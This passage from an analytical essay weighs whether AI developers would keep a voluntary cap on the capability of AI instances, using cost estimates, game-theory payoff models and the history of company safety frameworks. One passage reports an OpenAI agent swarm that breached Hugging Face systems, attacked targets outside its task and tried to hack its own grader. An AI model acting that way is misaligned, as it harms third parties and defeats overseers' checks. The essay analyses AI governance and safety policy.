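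By then, the capped developer would be selling something that many competitors could also make. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* reports that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell by around 90% in its first 16 months on the market. Selling more might not make up for the lower price. Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity just above one, so a 10% price cut would increase purchases by slightly more than 10% and leave revenue almost unchanged. The estimate comes from daily price differences between companies serving the same model, so it is weak evidence about changes over several years.

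The Toulouse economists also model how customers divide when cheap alternatives appear. Those who gain little from AI switch to the cheap models, while those who gain a great deal stay with the premium ones. A capped developer competing against uncapped rivals would be in the position of the cheap models and would lose its most profitable customers first. It would still have some protection, because customers evidently pay for qualities that capability scores don't measure. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured capability, but they accounted for less than 30% of usage.

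Freelance work shows how much a stronger model can be worth. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects, Claude Opus 5.5 on 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 20.8%. If attempts were independent, three attempts by Opus 5.5 would produce at least one success 51% of the time. At list prices, and if each attempt used the same number of tokens, those three would cost one and a half times as much as one attempt by Fable 5.2.

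That extra cost looks acceptable when an automatic test can pick out the good attempt, but freelance projects rarely come with one. The customer would have to inspect three finished pieces of work and recognise the good one. A model that couldn't handle a certain kind of file would also fail all three times. Many customers would pay double for the stronger model to avoid these problems.

The gap is much narrower on other work. On one test of computer use, Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 87.2%. On a hard programming benchmark, they scored 49.1% and 45.5%. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. Neither model is capped, so these comparisons measure only the value of one step in capability. They suggest that a ceiling would put a developer at a disadvantage mainly on long and difficult projects.

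A capped developer could still improve its products by making the same capability cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on most work, and according to Vonk's price comparison, its input and output tokens cost 40% as much. A ceiling at Fable 5.1's level would allow that kind of progress but rule out Fable 5.2, which more than doubled Fable 5.1's score of 17.9% on the freelance projects and cost 20% less per token. An uncapped rival can therefore offer greater capability at a lower price.

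### The developer's own demand

Developers also want stronger models for their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model speeds up the training code for a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In a second test, models suggested the next step at points in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Because the test used points where the researcher's choice could be improved, the result doesn't mean that the model has better judgement in general.

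The effect on research as a whole is less clear. In a poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output compared with having no AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.

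The evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. On those figures, removing AI would reduce the rate from 1.9 to about 1.2 times the earlier one. A ceiling would slow progress less than that, because researchers could keep using AI below the limit. The estimate is very uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

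Capped instances might also do much of this research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, scored by how much of a performance gap they closed. Working in parallel and sharing their findings, the agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and designed the scoring, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents also weren't capped, so the experiment is better evidence of the value of parallel work on a problem with a clear score than of what expert-level agents could do.

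A ceiling would also reduce the developer's need for fast research, since much of that research is meant to produce systems the company could no longer release. Research to lower operating costs and improve safety would still be worthwhile. Slower research would matter more to a developer that expected rivals to ignore the ceiling or expected the ceiling to end.

### What society would go without

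The developer's lost revenue leaves out effects that don't appear in its accounts, such as patients waiting longer for a treatment or accidents that the ceiling prevents. A ceiling could therefore be worthwhile for society and ruinous for the company, or the reverse.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives examples of what a developer might lose under a ceiling. In tests before release, the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices. They also took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in a form a computer can check. A large team of capped instances might still formalise a long proof, though more slowly, because the work divides into many small results that a computer can check one by one. But a problem in physics may require a single idea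 that no capped instance would have.

Some benefits don't depend much on further increases in capability. In its first weeks of work on important systems, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than people could fix them. A better vulnerability-finder would have added little until repairs caught up. *When AI builds itself* concludes that AI would bring major changes even if capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, because most of the economy had yet to absorb the existing models. A developer that adopted a ceiling would therefore probably lose few benefits at first, and more as businesses and laboratories made fuller use of the models they already had.

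### Safer designs that pay for themselves

Some safety measures earn back their cost within months, and their advocates call them alignment windfalls. The usual example is training models on human ratings of their answers, which made models less likely to suggest appalling things and much more useful to customers. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, applies the same reasoning to a design close to the one supporters of a ceiling want. The assistant breaks research tasks into small steps that people can supervise. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the results, so they value a process they can inspect.

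A developer could sell teams of capped instances to auditors, hospitals and law firms because each instance would leave work that a professional could read, and the customer could trace a mistake to the step where it happened. Part of the money spent on coordinating the instances would therefore go toward making their work easier to check, which these customers want.

But this gives the developer a reason to offer capped teams, not a reason to refuse to sell anything stronger. The same company could sell an inspectable team to a hospital and an uncapped model to a software firm. The cost of a ceiling is the loss of the second sale, and profits from the first offset it only if they depend on the company having no uncapped model. They might, if customers saw the ceiling as a sign of trustworthiness, much as some car buyers choose a brand for its reputation for safety.

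### The substitution dilemma

Supporters of a ceiling face a difficulty whether or not capped instances can replace a stronger model well. If they can, the tax is low, but the collective is nearly as powerful as the model the ceiling forbids. If they can't, the collective is less powerful, but the high tax gives developers a strong reason to abandon the rule. Reducing the tax, Christiano's second response, therefore also makes the collective more powerful.

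Supporters can reply that they want powerful systems made of parts that people can evaluate. Anthropic reports that one tester used Opus 5.5 to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day. A far more capable single model might do a job like this in ways that no programmer could follow. A group of capped instances would do it as thousands of small changes, each with a readable explanation and simple enough for a good programmer to understand. The finished software might be just as powerful, and reviewers could inspect any part that worried them.

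This reply is much stronger against accidents and hidden aims than against deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to attack a power grid doesn't care whether one mind or a thousand found the way in, and it doesn't help that an expert could understand each step if only the attacker reads them. A ceiling would have to come with limits on who can use large collectives and for what.

The reply also depends on how the instances replace the stronger model. Dividing a job into readable parts makes it easier to evaluate, but making 114 attempts and keeping whichever one passes a test does not, because the result is only as trustworthy as the test. In the earlier example with a 2% success rate and a checker that passes 5% of wrong answers, 71% of the answers that pass are wrong. A human expert would catch some of these, but would have to look for mistakes that the automatic check missed. A developer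 trying to get the most from weak instances would be tempted to rely on this kind of selection.

The dilemma is less severe if capped instances substitute well for a stronger model on some kinds of work and badly on others. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams gained most on financial analysis that could be divided into parts and lost most on planning, where each step depended on the last. If that pattern holds for large collectives, a ceiling would reduce performance little on work that people can divide and inspect, and a great deal on long chains of reasoning inside a single instance, which are harder to oversee. Developers would then lose the most performance where the ceiling improves safety most. One Minecraft benchmark with teams of up to four agents is thin evidence for this, and none of the experiments compared a large team of expert-level instances with a single superhuman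 model at equal cost.

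## Predicting whether a developer facing rivals would keep the ceiling

A developer that has accepted a ceiling must keep deciding whether to stick to it, usually without knowing what its rivals will do. If its rivals stick to it too, nobody loses customers to a stronger product. If they don't, the developer loses customers to them, and their stronger models are still dangerous. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when keeping the ceiling is in a developer's own interest.

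### A model with two developers

As an illustration, suppose two equally able developers share a market worth 100 points of profit. If both cap their instances, each earns 50. If only one exceeds the ceiling, its stronger model draws customers away, so it earns 80 and its rival earns 20. If both exceed it, each earns 50 again. Each developer that exceeds the ceiling also adds an expected accident cost, h, to both developers. This is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so h = 10 could mean a 10% chance of losing 100 points. It counts only the developers' own losses, not harm to the public.

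Each cell gives the first developer's result, then the second's.

| | Second caps | Second exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **First caps** | 50, 50 | 20 − h, 80 − h |
| **First exceeds** | 80 − h, 20 − h | 50 − 2h, 50 − 2h |

If the second developer caps, the first gains by exceeding when 80 − h is more than 50. If the second exceeds, the first gains by exceeding when 50 − 2h is more than 20 − h. Both conditions hold when h is below 30, so each developer then does better by exceeding, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both exceed and end up worse off than if both had capped. With h = 10, for example, each gets 30 instead of 50.

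Trust does not help in this game, because with h = 10 even a developer certain that its rival would cap could raise its own result from 50 to 70 by exceeding the ceiling. A penalty can make the ceiling hold if h plus the expected penalty (the probability of detection multiplied by the fine) is more than 30. With h = 10 and a one-in-two chance of detection, the fine must exceed 40. If the chance is one in five, the fine must exceed 100, which is more than the whole market earns.

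### When each would cap if the other did

Now change one payoff. A developer that exceeds alone gets 60 instead of 80, and its capped rival still gets 20. This might happen if some customers refused to depend on a product that only one company sold. With h = 15, the results are:

| | Second caps | Second exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **First caps** | 50, 50 | 5, 45 |
| **First exceeds** | 45, 5 | 20, 20 |

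A developer does better by making the same choice it expects its rival to make. If the rival caps, capping yields 50 points and exceeding the ceiling yields 45. If the rival exceeds the ceiling, exceeding it too yields 20 and capping yields 5. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It arises here because a developer gains only 10 points by getting ahead, before subtracting losses from accidents, but loses 30 by falling behind.

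Each developer's choice now depends on how confident it is that its rival will cap. If it thinks the rival will cap with probability q, capping is better when 50q + 5(1 − q) is greater than 45q + 20(1 − q), so q must be above 75%. A developer that was 70% sure of its rival would break the ceiling, though it would prefer that both kept it. With good evidence that the rival was complying, it would keep the ceiling even without a fine. A fine would also work, mostly by making each developer more confident that the other, facing the same fine, would cap. An expected penalty of 5 would lower the necessary confidence from 75% to 50%.

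Public statements don't settle whether developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. Their answers fit an assurance game, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides sincerely prefer joint restraint and each would still cheat. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, also fits both games.

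### Racing for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model, which predates today's AI industry. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The winner then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

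When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
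|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity generally raise the risk here. But adding teams can lower it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

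Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a leader that sees a close second cuts safety to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak gambles. Checks on a ceiling need not have this effect, because they can show that a rival's model is under the limit without showing how strong it is. Later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualifies the result. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), they found that revealing capabilities usually lowers risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

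### When safety costs more at higher capability

Jensen and colleagues model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Using an amount X on performance gives a performance level p = BX^β, and using an amount Y on safety gives odds of avoiding a disaster equal to AY^α p^(−θ). A and B are constants, β and α measure how much extra computation improves performance and safety respectively, and θ measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

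Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1. A developer that doubles its performance halves its odds of avoiding a disaster, and needs four times as much computation for safety to restore them. If θ is 2, it needs sixteen times as much. A ceiling saves a developer this growing expense only if the developer would have paid for the extra safety. For a developer that would have, the ceiling costs less than the sales it loses.

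In the model, identical developers respond to more expensive computing power by spending less on both performance and safety. Lower performance makes safety easier to achieve, while lower safety spending makes it harder. The first effect is larger, and the outcome safer, only if θ is greater than α/β. When safety does not become much harder at higher capability, a price rise reduces safety.

Cheap computing power for a single careful developer is also an unreliable remedy. A huge subsidy lets it win and still take precautions, but a modest one may provoke rivals to take more risks to catch up. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the model's creators, instead suggests discounts for developers that pass a safety audit. In the first game above, with h = 10, giving any developer that capped a discount worth more than 20 points would keep both under the ceiling, as would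 an expected penalty of that size.

### How much the leader wins

The 80 to 20 split assumes that a stronger model wins most of the market. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much this assumption matters. Gan models three companies moving from AI that automates coding to top-expert-dominating AI, the level where Plan A would stop. The companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on research, so they choose only how fast to get there.

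A company that slows down for a month reduces the risk of catastrophe but may lose the lead. With N companies, it accepts the delay only if the reduction in cumulative hazard is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's figures, the threshold for three companies is 8.3% a month. For a rule that binds all three it is only 0.25%, because nobody loses ground to a rival. The companies spend 50% of their computing power on research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If being early mattered half as much, they would spend 8% and the chance would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance would be 81%.

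These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario and set κ so that companies would choose to spend 50% on research. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, competition for the prize explains less of the racing. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the race, which would matter a great deal to a company that kept the ceiling.

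Gan also tests what happens if one company slows almost to a stop. Its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three slowed that much, it would fall to 6%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about setting an example. In their model, rivals may slow down if one company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint leads rivals to slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and to speed up if the prize is small. In either model, a rival that slows down somewhat may still not stay under a ceiling.

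### Who bears the accidents

In the two-developer model, a developer that exceeds the ceiling creates a cost of 2h but bears only half of it. If it had to bear the whole cost, it would cap once h passed 15 instead of 30. Liability for damage could therefore have some of the effect of a fine. The cost of an accident such as a leak of customers' data already falls mainly on the company responsible, but the cost of a catastrophe does not. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs are based on a disaster that hits every firm equally.

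The model also assumes that a second developer exceeding the ceiling adds as much danger as the first. If instead the whole danger appears as soon as anyone exceeds it, because one uncontrolled system is enough for a catastrophe, then a developer whose rival has exceeded the ceiling always gains 30 points by doing the same, however large h is. With h = 40, a developer gets 40 points by exceeding alone and 50 if both cap, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But a developer still needs to be more than 75% sure that its rival will cap before it does so itself.

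Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms may race even when they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This may explain why people who warn about AI also build it. Even a developer that thinks the danger is very high might therefore not keep the ceiling when its rivals don't.

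### When developers disagree about the danger

The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely a developer must think a catastrophe is before it would rather no one built superintelligence than build it alone. If winning is worth W, a catastrophe is worth −D and the probability of catastrophe is q, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. Restraint by everyone is worth 0, so it is better when q is greater than W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If the two are equal, it is 50%. The writer Hunter Ash has roughly this in mind when he argues that deterrence needs a probability of catastrophe well above one half.

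Amodei and Elon Musk have both given estimates of 10% or more, so the post concludes that cooperation should be possible by the lab leaders' own standards. That conclusion depends on how the leaders weigh the two outcomes, and a reader of the post objected that someone who hopes AI will cure ageing may value winning very highly. The post also compares building with nothing happening, whereas a developer under a ceiling would still have a profitable business, which makes restraint more attractive.

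Developers don't need to agree on the exact value of h to keep the ceiling, but one sceptic can be enough to break it. In the second game, suppose one developer believes h is 15 and the other believes it is 5. The sceptic expects 55 from exceeding alone and 50 from capping, so it exceeds, and it would also exceed if the other did. The cautious developer can work this out, so it exceeds too, because it estimates that it will then get 20 rather than 5. Better evidence that the cautious developer is complying would not change the sceptic's choice. The sceptic would need convincing evidence about the danger, or a penalty for exceeding.

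### Deciding again and again

Developers release models several times a year, so if one exceeds the ceiling, a rival can retaliate by exceeding it too. In the first game with h = 10, a developer gets 50 in each period while both cap, 70 while it cheats undetected, and 30 once both exceed the ceiling. If detection takes k periods and each period counts δ times as much as the one before, a developer does at least as well by keeping the ceiling as by cheating when δ^k is at least one half. With quarterly periods, this allows detection to take up to six quarters if δ is 0.9, but only three if δ is 0.8.

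The value of δ depends on how patient a developer is and on whether rivals will still be able to punish it later. If a developer thinks a year above the ceiling would give it a permanent lead, the threat of punishment will do little to deter it. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development fails the conditions under which repetition supports cooperation: patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can see. But Dasdan also assumes that a developer gains by breaking ranks whatever others do, which isn't true in an assurance game.

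Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse a continuing race in which whether a developer would keep the ceiling depends on how great the danger is. Two firms choose how fast to develop, up to a speed of 1, while safety research raises the safe level of capability at speed g. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Above the safe level, both firms face a disaster rate λ, constant in the simplest case.

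- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and keeping to the safe level is not stable.
- If λ is between that figure and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to the safe level are both stable, as in an assurance game.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe level is stable and unrestrained racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.8, the firms race if g is 0.1, could either race or hold back if g is 0.5, and have a stable way to hold back, but no stable race, if g is 0.9. The safe level in this model always rises, so the results don't apply directly to a fixed ceiling. But a ceiling that never moved would resemble the case where g is close to zero, in which holding back is hardest to sustain. Developers would probably find it easier to keep a limit that rose as safety research progressed, because they would give up less growth by waiting.

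Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle case. Firms that can hide new models until release stay at the safe level only if that delay is short enough. *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models something closer to a ceiling, because a firm that stops stays at the same capability for good. In that model, racing until disaster can be a stable outcome when each firm is slow to detect what the other is doing. Faster detection usually helps, but it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. An agreement to cap on the same date, with checks beforehand, would reduce that temptation.

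Experiments suggest that people fear falling behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a typical game, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han, that lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, two players choose either a safe step, which moves them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5 but raises their chance of losing everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The risk in the game described by *Humans Are More Diverse* falls only on the player who takes it, so such experiments provide little evidence about shared catastrophes. They do suggest that the developer most likely to abandon a ceiling is one that has just lost the lead.

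### More rivals and newcomers

Each additional rival makes it harder for a developer to be sure that all the others will cap. In the second game, a developer needs to be more than 75% sure that its single rival will cap. If one defector among several rivals does as much damage as that single rival did, the developer must be more than 75% sure that all of them will cap. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of capping, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two rivals but 73% with three, which is too low for the developer to keep the ceiling. Gan's threshold for accepting a month's delay similarly rises from 5.0% with two companies to 10.6% with four.

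Most of these models also fix the list of players. Jensen and colleagues allow no entry or exit, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players while acknowledging that the real race may include more companies and smaller states. Newcomers matter more under a ceiling than under a pacing agreement because the leaders stop advancing, so an outsider that is two years behind will eventually catch up. If it then goes past the ceiling, it can win the customers the members have turned away. The members could tolerate small or distant outsiders for a while, but would need a way to bring them in before those outsiders reached the ceiling.

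### Competing on safety

Some people argue that rivalry can make companies safer, because customers avoid dangerous products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In their model, θ is low or even negative in such cases, so better performance and better safety go together.

For this to protect a ceiling, the stronger model must win fewer customers. In the two-developer model, suppose a developer that alone exceeds the ceiling takes g points of profit from its capped rival, where g was originally 30. If g is less than h, each developer caps regardless of what the other does. With h = 10, the market must split more evenly than 60 to 40 when only one developer exceeds the ceiling. The capped developer then keeps enough business that staying under the ceiling is worthwhile without a fine or agreement.

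Customers would behave this way only if they could tell which product is safer before they buy, and if the ceiling itself were what made it safer. If an uncapped model with good safeguards looks just as reliable, they have no reason to prefer a capped one. The harm must also fall on the people who choose the product, as it does when a hospital buys an unreliable system. But no customer can escape a worldwide catastrophe by choosing a different supplier, so customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent one.

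## Judging voluntary restraint by what companies have done

AI companies have restrained themselves in several ways, but none has capped how capable each AI instance can be. They have promised safeguards for dangerous models, paused some training for a few weeks and limited who may use certain products. These measures restrict a company less than a cap would, because it can still build a stronger model later. A company that drops a mild restraint because of its rivals would be unlikely to keep a strict one, though a two-week pause doesn't show that a company would accept a permanent limit.

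### What the safety frameworks promise

In a safety framework, a company lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and says what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes conditions for halting development among the features these documents share.

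Such conditions resemble a ceiling, but the thresholds concern particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, rather than human-level ability in general. A company may also go beyond a threshold once it has suitable safeguards, whereas a ceiling would forbid that however good the safeguards were.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches "High" in any of these areas needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In self-improvement, one test is whether the model is a superhuman research scientist. This test is the closest the framework comes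 to a human-level cap, but OpenAI sets the standard for safeguards itself and can resume development once it meets that standard.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one sabotage by AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets, and one automated research. For each, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans consist of safeguards, monitoring, security research and published risk reports, and none of them requires it to stop.

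The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for the company's models. When tests suggest that a model is close to one, Google DeepMind prepares a response plan, which may include pausing release or further development.

| Company and version | At the most serious thresholds | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist | May reduce its safeguards, under conditions |
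| Anthropic, July 2026 | Add safeguards, monitoring and reports | Makes no promise to delay, unless it is clearly ahead |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Follow a response plan, which may include a halt | May not adopt the safeguards itself |

OpenAI sets fairly demanding conditions for loosening its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and judge that loosening its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. If two companies both followed this rule, only the one with stricter safeguards could loosen them, and only to a level still stricter than the other's.

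Anthropic promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

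Neither promise could keep a fixed ceiling in place for long. A company that stops while its rivals continue eventually loses its lead, and the first promise then lapses. The second promise resembles the assurance game described earlier, in which a developer restrains itself if it is confident that others will. It requires evidence about every competitor near the frontier, and it commits Anthropic to matching their precautions, which might not include a limit on capability.

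Both promises may soon matter. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress and the pace looks likely to keep rising. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which is close to double, though the range of reasonable estimates was wide.

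### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

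Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0. It had previously started from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors did not have similar ones, but it now starts from weaker future requirements and strengthens them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not promise to do so.

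Anthropic dropped the promise mainly because of competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise before any rival had forced it to.

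As a second reason, Williams and Freund report that a company has an incentive to decide that its model hasn't reached a threshold if reaching it would trigger a costly pause. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic raised the threshold to avoid crossing it, since such a rewrite takes time to prepare. But a voluntary ceiling would create the same incentive, probably with far more money at stake.

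People disagree about how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments, though he accepts that it was easy to get a different impression. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of that post, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

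Who can change the policy matters more for a ceiling than what employees said about it. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026. Most of the later changes were small, and some strengthened outside review. But a ceiling adopted in the same way would last only as long as the company's leaders wanted it to.

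### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI restrained itself several times in 2026, usually after one of its models had done something alarming. In July, it paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that employees had found new kinds of failure that the company's tests before release had missed. OpenAI used those failures to design new tests.

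The Hugging Face incident, in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the platform's systems, had much wider effects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

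In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. This tested its promise to halt. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company promised to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

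OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that did not yet meet the new security rules. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI had used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models, and described the delays and expense as considerable.

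On 1 September, OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that rating (*Path to Astra*, 2026). By the time Siddiqui (2026) reported on the company ten days later, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy demand. OpenAI was therefore selling a model above its highest danger threshold within five weeks of the first warning, with added safeguards and limits on the model's strongest cyber tools.

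That may be consistent with the framework, which allows a Critical model if the safeguards are adequate. But OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and in August 2026, with Astra already built, it was still rewriting the framework. Outsiders get little assurance about where development will stop if a company revises a limit as its product reaches it.

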